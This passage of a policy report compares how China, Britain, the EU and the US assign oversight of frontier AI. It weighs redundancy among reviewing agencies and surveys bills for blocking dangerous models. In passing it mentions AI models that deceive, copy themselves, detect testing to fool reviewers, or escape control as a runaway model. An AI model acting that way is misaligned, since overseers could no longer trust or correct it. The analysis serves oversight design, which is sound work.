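China has no single regulator for frontier AI. The nearest equivalent is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Xi Jinping, so it can draw on the Party's authority when it deals with other ministries. The main duties are as follows:

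- The Cyberspace Administration registers public AI services and supervises online content.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology develops the AI industry and many of its technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research ethics and serves as the office of a second Party commission, on science and technology.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and investigates cybercrime.
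- The Ministry of Commerce controls exports of technology.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits "the state" to stronger monitoring of AI risks and closer safety supervision, but it doesn't specify which of these bodies should do the work.

#### Registration

Seven Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. Under Article 17, a company must complete a safety assessment and register before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the national one. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services.

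The tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers. A technical document from February 2024 required companies to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The document also urged companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. A national standard with similar content tests replaced it in November 2025.

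Registration lets officials keep a chatbot from the public until its developer satisfies them, a power that no American agency has. They can also inspect a registered service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. But Article 2 of the measures exempts models that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The science ministry's ethics rules cover some of this research. Since December 2023, for example, they have required a second review by outside experts when a team builds a highly autonomous decision system for uses that could endanger health or safety.

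#### Emergencies, diplomacy and exports

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks. If a runaway model disrupted computer networks, the Cyberspace Administration would probably coordinate the response, because an older plan for cybersecurity incidents gives it that role. The police and the industry ministry would handle the parts that fall under their authority. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant cyber incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These deadlines are much shorter than the one in CISA's unfinished rule. Officials can learn about damage to a network from these reports, but not about a model that behaved dangerously in a laboratory without damaging anything.

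China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is not a government agency but a network of universities, laboratories and state-linked research institutes, founded in early 2025. It represents China in international discussions and has no power over developers. An outsider who raises a safety concern with the association therefore depends on one of its members to pass it on to a ministry.

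China's commerce ministry became more important in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which the American export letter of June restricted. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

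Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance. The commerce ministry may therefore learn about models that the Cyberspace Administration has had no reason to examine.

### Has a named body brought better information or quicker action?

The best evidence that a named body improves information comes from Britain. In late November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham had them publish the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They also warned that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). By then, CAISI in the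 United States had stopped publishing its assessments.

Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, called its first trends report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the pace of frontier AI, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. She was judging her own institute's work, but OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute in their safety documents, which offers some outside support for her view. A clear role may have helped the institute, but so may its much larger budget.

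The EU's experience is less encouraging. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. OpenAI disclosed the breach 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, so the breach wasn't a fair test of those powers. But the duty to report serious incidents had been in force for almost a year, and in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been.

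There is little sign that governments act faster when a named body is responsible. The American government imposed its June export controls in about a day, although no agency was clearly responsible. Three months after the Commission's powers began, its only known steps against OpenAI and Anthropic were requests for information. But the Commission's slower procedure lets a company see which rule it may have broken and respond before being punished, while Anthropic had little chance to do either when the American controls were imposed.

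British ministers responded to the institute's letter within days with a Cabinet committee and a request for transparency, but neither obliges a developer to do anything. China can move quickly against services it dislikes. In August 2023, Apple removed about 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the registration rules took effect. That shows control over what the public can use, but there is no well-documented case of Chinese officials stopping a model because of its hacking ability or a loss of control.

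Much of the evidence needed to compare the three systems properly is missing. The British institute doesn't regularly report how often its findings have delayed a release, and the Commission hasn't published the companies' answers to its questions. China publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. Britain and the EU also deal largely with the same few American companies, which may share information with them partly because of pressure from Washington.

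The table applies the five tests of ownership to each government as of early December 2026.

| Test | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The AI Security Institute studies and tests models, but no statute sets out its duties | The AI Office enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, outside national security | The Cyberspace Administration covers public services; ministries share the rest |
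| Legal power | None for the institute; the government has proposed powers in the cyber bill | Yes, including access, withdrawal and large fines, but perhaps not over unreleased models | Yes, over public services; much less over internal models |
| Information | From willing companies | From compulsory reports and requests, with little ability to check them | From registration and rapid cyber incident reports, but mostly not about dangerous abilities |
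| Staff | Strong | Thin, with 36 people in the evaluation unit | Not publicly known |
| Someone to answer | The AI minister and the prime minister, to Parliament | The Commission, to the European Parliament and the courts | Agency heads, to the Party leadership |

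## Is one responsible body better than several?

The British, European and Chinese examples don't settle whether one responsible body is better than several. Scholars of public administration have debated the question since the 1960s, using examples such as food inspection and nuclear security. The answer depends largely on whether the agencies back one another up and whether they judge independently.

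### The case for one owner

When several agencies share responsibility for a danger, each can assume that another will handle the parts it doesn't want, and those parts can end up with no one handling them. Loss of control of commercial models is in this position today. A single agency with a statutory duty to deal with all the risks of frontier AI could not assume that any of them were another agency's responsibility.

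Companies would also know whom to call, so officials wouldn't have to learn of something like the Fable 5 jailbreak by chance. If every report went to one office, its staff could notice when several developers had similar accidents. The government could also put its few AI experts on one team, instead of having agencies compete to hire them.

A single responsible body is easier to hold to account than several. Freeman and Rossi (2012) warn in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that agencies may neglect a shared duty because each can blame the others for a failure. Companies can also play agencies against one another. During the 2008 financial crisis, large banks' appeals to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve seem to have weakened a third regulator's efforts to deal with failing banks. A developer that disliked CAISI's findings could similarly appeal to a department that wanted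 to use its model.

Sharing responsibility among several bodies can be expensive and still leave gaps. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety, and in 2008 GAO criticized the system for inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between the Chinese government and private contractors and found that contractors' compliance costs were higher where the bureaucracy had more redundancy.

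### The case for several

Frontier AI could harm banks, hospitals and power plants in different ways, and the people who understand those institutions mostly work for the agencies that already oversee them. A central AI agency would struggle to hire all these experts, and if it succeeded, the other agencies would lose them.

One agency is also easier to pressure politically than several. During CAISI's turmoil in 2026, the government could still rely on the NSA's tests of Mythos.

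Lobbyists have to win over more officials when several agencies share a decision. But Freeman and Rossi point out that this protection can fail if each agency has a veto, because an industry can then block any shared decision by capturing one agency.

A single body may also have to balance safety against other goals, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Policymakers tried to fix this problem in offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf oil spill, and *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) studies it with a mathematical model. In the model, competing missions harm an agency's performance, but one agency can still do better than two if the work behind the missions needs close coordination. This could be true of AI, because the engineers who help an agency use an AI model may be the best people to test it.

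Finally, overlap can reveal mistakes that an organization wouldn't notice by itself. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying more than $400 million for an average rocket launch. It learned how excessive this was only when SpaceX built a rocket that could reach low Earth orbit for under $100 million.

### Landau's argument for redundancy

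The best-known defense of overlap is political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It begins with an emergency landing on a flight Landau took, which the pilot made safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau argued that governments should learn from this. Reformers usually wanted to remove every duplicated function, which would leave the public with no protection when the one remaining agency made a mistake.

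He relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that engineers can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Each extra part multiplies the chance of total failure by a fraction, so a few cheap parts can be safer than one expensive part. If one reviewer of frontier models misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones, and a second, equally good reviewer works independently, both will miss a dangerous model only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

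The table shows how much this result depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can stop a release | 1% |
| The same, but 5% of dangerous models fool both reviewers for the same reason | About 5% |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other, so that each misses 40% | 16% |
| Two independent reviewers who must agree before anyone stops a release | 19% |

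Several agencies can all miss a risk for the same reason (the third row), and this is a serious problem for AI. If CAISI and the NSA both test a version of a model that the developer has chosen, neither will find an ability that appears only in another version. A model that can tell when someone is testing it might also fool both agencies.

The last row shows why the power to act matters as much as the number of reviewers. If two reviewers must agree to stop a release, a mistake by either one lets a dangerous model through. But if either can stop a release alone, they will hold up more harmless models. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, the two together will hold up 19 percent.

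### When agencies rely on each other

Landau's argument assumes that adding a part doesn't change how the other parts behave. This assumption is more reasonable for a rudder than for people. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examined the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after September 11, and warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

Sagan described three ways this could happen. An extra part can make the whole system fail, as when an additional aircraft engine catches fire, and an extra guard may be working for the terrorists. Guards may be less careful because they expect their colleagues to deal with any trouble (social shirking). The people in charge may take more risks because they feel safer (overcompensation). All three could happen with AI. Each additional agency that holds details of an unreleased model gives foreign spies another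 target. Each agency may also assume that another has run the difficult tests, and a developer may test less carefully because the government is testing too.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force and found that adding guards could be counterproductive when some were disloyal. Shirking wasted effort and made the problem of disloyal guards worse, while overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't establish how strong the effects are in practice.

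Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes the same criticism of Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each new guard reduces effectiveness by a fixed proportion, in which case it never falls to zero. He also notes that there are no public data on the true size of the effect. Adding guards could even make each one more effective, because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away.

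Even Sagan's assumption favors having a second agency review AI models. If a lone reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous models, and so misses 10 percent, his assumption implies that two reviewers would each catch 75 percent and together miss about 6 percent. On the same assumption, it would take five reviewers to do worse than one. Two reviewers would do worse than one only if each missed more than about 32 percent, which would require a lot of neglect.

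Bunn suggests measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. Governments could do something similar with AI by giving each agency models in which testers had hidden a dangerous ability, and counting how many of those abilities the agency found.

Agencies may also disagree about their goals. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a politician who decides how many agencies should do a job, when each agency has its own goals and chooses how hard to work. Having several agencies helps most when none of them shares the politician's goals, but several can do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others. A politician who can take the job away from the first agency may also not need a second.

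Ting's model helps explain why Congress and a president might want different arrangements. Members of Congress who distrust the president's choice have a much stronger reason to want a second reviewer than a president who trusts the NSA and can move its work elsewhere by order, who has little need for one.

### Backups and chains

Agencies that share a field don't always back each other up. Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy" because agencies often have related but different jobs. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both challenge the same merger. But the Department of Agriculture mostly inspects meat, while the Food and Drug Administration covers most other foods, so neither is much of a backup for the other.

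Much of the American arrangement for AI is a chain in which one office hears about a problem, another judges how serious it is, and a third has the legal power to act. If a chain depends on four agencies and each does its part 90 percent of the time, the chain works about 66 percent of the time. Landau's argument doesn't support this kind of division, because adding another agency to a chain makes it less reliable.

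Merging the agencies wouldn't necessarily close the gaps between them. Freeman and Rossi argue that a merger often turns a dispute between agencies into a dispute within one. For example, CAISI's tests had little influence on its own department's decision on the June export controls.

Freeman and Rossi would instead improve how agencies work together. The table gives some of their examples, with a possible use of each for frontier AI.

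| Tool | Existing example | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Required consultation with a public reply | The EPA publishes other departments' comments on pesticide rules, with its answers | The NSA director answers CAISI's objections in writing, leaving out secrets |
| Advice that an agency must normally follow | Energy regulators follow wildlife agencies' advice on dams unless it conflicts with the law | Officials adopt the safeguards CAISI recommends unless they can show a legal conflict |
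| Required consent | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement to rules on coal mining waste | The NSA and CAISI must both approve the end of a review |
| Written agreement | In 1954 two agencies agreed that normally only one would pursue a given drug advertiser | The NSA and CAISI agree who will run which tests |
| Joint rule | The EPA and the highway safety agency set standards for cars together | Several agencies accept the same incident report |
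| Referee | A council led by the Treasury settles disputes between financial regulators | A named official settles disputes about a model within a day |

These tools suit different problems. Agencies can sign a written agreement quickly, but courts generally can't enforce it, and agencies often leave old ones in place for years. A joint rule takes longer but binds companies, and the agencies can't quietly abandon it. When agencies strongly disagree, they need someone else to settle the dispute.

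The joint car rule is encouraging because the EPA and the highway safety agency shared data without giving up their independence. After decades of working mostly separately, they formed joint technical teams for this rule and examined each other's estimates, and the highway safety agency used the EPA's research to improve its model. But each agency kept its own model, so they could still catch each other's mistakes.

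AI agencies could each finish their tests before seeing the others' results. This is possible because overlap and coordination are separate choices, as Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*. Agencies can do the same job without working together, or work together on different jobs.

Congress could write such arrangements into law. Bijal Shah warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* (2018) that this may make it less clear who in the executive branch is accountable, and may give agencies some independence from the president. People worried about political pressure on AI testers might see that independence as an advantage.

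*Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran 2011) favors overlap when Congress designs programs but not when agencies carry them out. A similar compromise could work for AI, with several agencies looking for dangers and one deciding what to do about them. The deciding agency would need a duty to respond to the others' warnings, or it could ignore them.

### The Department of Homeland Security

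In November 2002 Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi call this the most significant government reorganization in fifty years and think it was politically possible only because of the September 11 attacks. They consider it "highly debatable" whether the merger made the government more efficient or effective.

Some old disputes between agencies continued after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. The Drug Enforcement Administration stayed in the Justice Department, while the new department took over customs and immigration investigators who also worked on drug smuggling. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the arrangements between the two groups could lead to duplicate investigations and put officers in danger.

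FEMA had reported directly to the president before the merger, but when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, it was a small part of a department created to fight terrorism. Reviews by the White House and Congress found serious failures of planning and coordination. The merger wasn't the only cause, since state and local authorities also made mistakes and the storm might have overwhelmed an independent FEMA. But in 2006 Congress partly reversed the merger by giving FEMA more autonomy within the department and letting its head advise the president directly.

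The merger made one secretary responsible for coordinating the federal response to a disaster, but it did less to simplify oversight by Congress. The 9/11 Commission counted at least 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department. It recommended a single committee in each chamber, but legislators kept most of the existing arrangement.

### The Director of National Intelligence

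The 9/11 Commission also found that intelligence agencies had failed to combine what they knew about the hijackers. In December 2004 Congress created the Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies, and assigned the National Counterterrorism Center to combine intelligence about terrorism.

The director of national intelligence had unusually strong powers for a coordinator, including some control over budgets and staff. But the Pentagon kept its own large intelligence agencies, and the director still had to negotiate with it. The director also couldn't always prevail over the CIA. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director, tried to choose the senior American intelligence officer in some foreign countries, a role that traditionally went to the CIA's local chief. The CIA objected, and the White House sided with the CIA.

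On December 25, 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. A White House review found that the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had deliberately overlapping duties, and that analysts at both had access to the information they needed but did not put it together. In May 2010, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that no agency had considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, even though Congress had created the center largely for that purpose.

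The failure supports Sagan's warning that a backup can fail along with the agency it is supposed to back up. It also shows that a statutory duty may not be enough if an agency's staff don't organize their work around it.

Still, an earlier case shows that when agencies overlap, one can catch another's error, though someone with power has to listen. In 2002 the CIA concluded that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about enrichment equipment, thought the tubes were probably for something else, and they were right. The official intelligence estimate recorded their dissent, but the White House used the tubes in its case for war anyway.

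Neither reorganization shows much about how well a single body responsible for AI would work, because most of the agencies involved already had substantial legal powers and the main problem was getting them to work together. Combining every existing office that works on frontier AI would still leave the government without a clear power to stop a dangerous model.

### Resilience

A third view is that the choice of agency matters less than how well society can withstand harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people who can't predict dangers should usually invest in recovery instead of trying to prevent every accident. For AI, this would mean repairing software faster, keeping backups that an attacker can't reach, and making sure hospitals can treat patients without computers.

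These measures have a big advantage over any licensing agency because they work wherever a model comes from. An American regulator may be able to delay an American company's release, but it can't recall a foreign model that people have already downloaded. Better security also protects against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if predictions about AI turn out to be wrong.

Resilience alone is a less convincing answer to dangers that could spread faster than people can recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but it can't undo deaths from an engineered disease. Wildavsky's approach also relies on learning from small failures, but the first serious loss of control might not be small.

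Governments also need to assign responsibility for resilience. The EPA withdrew its cybersecurity policy for water systems, for example, and someone still has to decide who will pay to protect the smallest systems.

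## What new arrangements have been proposed?

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). None of the bills that would change who is responsible for frontier AI had become law by early December, and all of them will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so the current texts matter mainly as drafts for next year.

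The biggest disagreement is over the power to stop a model. Some proposals would give CAISI more money but not that power. Others would give the power to the Commerce Department or a new agency, or require the government to ask a court to stop the model.

### A stronger CAISI

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI the $84 million a year it thinks the center needs, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It doesn't ask for new legal powers. Each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overhead. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

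Commerce could find some of the money without Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. CAISI's small budget is therefore partly the department's choice. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. The foundation would mostly pay for extras such as fellowships. But AI developers might donate through it to the center that tests their models, so the foundation would need strict rules on who could give.

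A more ambitious plan from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes turning CAISI into "CAISI+," with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Its director would by law be the main adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees and put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

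These rights might have helped in June, when CAISI's tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little influence on the export controls. A director with the right to call a meeting could have presented the results before Commerce sent its letter, though officials could still have ignored the director's advice.

Part of the setup money would pay for a secure computing center. Some tests require a model's weights, and a government building that held several developers' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. FAS therefore proposes that the center have no outside network connections and be able to resist hackers working for a foreign government. It might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its models in 2024.

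FAS leaves open whether CAISI+ should have legal power over companies. Under its proposal, the White House would study existing laws and then tell Congress whether the center needed mandatory incident reporting, subpoena power or guaranteed access to models.

Congress could also establish CAISI in law without expanding it. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 would have done this for the center's predecessor. In February 2026, a senator introduced a similarly named bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

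Critics of voluntary testing have asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups made the request in a September letter to the Senate, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow.

### A new agency or board

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI instead. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body that September, but their 2025 proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would rely on the Department of Energy instead.

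In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme risks, meaning biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. A developer would have needed a license before releasing certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The senators didn't choose who would issue the licenses, but they listed four options:

- A new interagency committee, similar to the one that reviews foreign investment.
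- The Commerce Department, which could use NIST's experts and its export-control bureau.
- The Department of Energy, which has the national laboratories and long experience with secrets.
- A new agency.

An interagency committee could draw on experts from several departments, but disagreements between the departments might delay a license. An existing department could start sooner than a new agency but would have other goals to balance. In December 2024 the four senators and a fifth, Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill that would have given the job to the Commerce Department, with a new AI safety review office. The bill expired a few weeks later.

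The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, would create an AI Risk Board within NIST. Commerce, NIST, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. Commerce would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. The board would work out how to identify dangerous abilities, but the NSA would test the models. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

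If a developer didn't comply, NIST would notify the Attorney General. The developer would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, and could then face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would legally require a review similar to the voluntary one under the June order. But developers still wouldn't have to follow the NSA's advice, so a developer could submit a dangerous model on time and release it three weeks later. The bill also covers only models that could do well at seriously risky tasks, and a developer would have to judge whether its model qualified before the NSA had tested it.

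PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner has also sponsored a bill that would create an AI Safety Board, which would have access to models 45 days before release. In September he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner promised to keep trying, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

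The furthest-reaching proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Unlike Commerce or Energy, a new agency could start without a duty to promote AI. But enforcing the ban would require deciding whether a model is superintelligent, which is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

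### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to spread duties among existing agencies by law. Their June discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Obernolte, 2026), would also block state laws on AI development for three years. It covers subjects ranging from frontier models to liquid cooling. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as an "all-hands-on-deck approach" that would write existing programs into law.

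The draft would establish CAISI in law and give it a director, but the center would write only "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards," according to a news story on ArcaMax. In the same story, the technology industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A developer's duties would depend on its size, as the table shows.

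| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register with Commerce; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; normally send Commerce a summary of internal risks every three months |
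| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would have the harder job of deciding whether the framework and other precautions were good enough, including for models that the company used only internally. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The British committee that examined this question thought ministers should decide which risks were acceptable, but under the FRONTIER Act, private organizations licensed by the under secretary would make much of that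 decision.

A verifier might be lenient with a developer because it wants to be hired again. To prevent this, the bill would require the under secretary to revoke the license of any verifier that lost its independence and, in most cases, of any that approved inadequate precautions. But it would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason for them to be careful.

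The bill would greatly improve the government's information. Any loss of control would be a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt, whereas California requires a death or injury. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so developers might interpret it narrowly until Commerce wrote more detailed rules.

### Commerce's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power would cover training and internal use as well as release. It would work in three steps:

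1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip the usual warning and chance to fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making new findings.

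A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

A developer could challenge a final order in federal court, but it couldn't challenge a provisional order until a final one followed, unless its objection was constitutional. The June export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under this bill could begin and end without a court reviewing it.

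The bill would not guarantee better technical advice than Lutnick had in June. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice, and could issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. The bill would, however, require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days.

No one else in the executive branch, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would settle who is responsible for stopping a model. It would probably also rule out using the Defense Production Act to divert a developer's computers away from a dangerous project. A president could still pressure or replace the Secretary. An agency might also give another reason, such as espionage, and leave the courts to decide whether that was its real reason.

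The power might not be enough to deal with the runaway model in the emergency scenario. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps them do what the order forbids. A cloud company with unauthorized copies of the model on its servers might argue that the order doesn't bind it, because it isn't helping the developer do anything.

The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a similar limit.

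The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for this ban. State attorneys general could still receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules. A single set of rules would be simpler for developers, but if Commerce enforced it weakly, California could no longer make up for it with new rules of its own.

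### Other drafts in Congress

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have discussed a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, took these terms from a Reuters report based on interviews with Senate aides and others.

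Senators in bipartisan talks on AI safety hadn't agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. No text was public in mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

A duty of care could help even with dangers that no official had thought to test for. But courts usually apply such duties after someone has been harmed, so the power to block releases would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

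House members have written other plans. A bill reported in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a broad bipartisan AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

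### What AI companies have proposed

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It would apply to dangers that could cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only the Commerce Department could effectively stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. But evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before blocking a model.

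Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Its court requirement is easier to defend than its lack of licenses. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June. But officials would need convincing evidence before acting, and they might not have it in the first hours of an emergency. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

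In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work in their offices. The government could block risky training. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Unlike most of the other plans, this one directly addresses rapid AI research driven by AI, which no federal agency is responsible for.

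OpenAI's preference for a civilian tester over the NSA is compatible with Anthropic's draft, which would rely on a civilian department to stop models.

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. This is a reasonable worry about some of the companies' ideas, because large companies can afford lawyers and audits more easily than new competitors can, and they would benefit from replacing strict state laws with a weaker federal one. The accusation is less convincing for limits on training, which would hold back the leading developers most. The FRONTIER Act also reserves its most expensive duties for very large developers, so a small competitor wouldn't have to pay for a verifier.

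### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who judges a model | Who can block it | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's plan | CAISI, if companies cooperate | Nobody | No new role |
| CAISI+ | CAISI+, if companies cooperate | Nobody, until Congress grants a power | CAISI+ warns the president |
| Four senators' framework, 2024 | A licensing body | The licensing body | Not specified |
| Warner's July bill | The NSA, after the board defines dangerous abilities | Nobody, once the NSA has had 21 days' access | Not specified |
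| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a Commerce license | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, for orders to developers |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Not agreed | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators without a license | Commerce, after convincing a court | Commerce, after convincing a court |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The government, including during training | Not specified |

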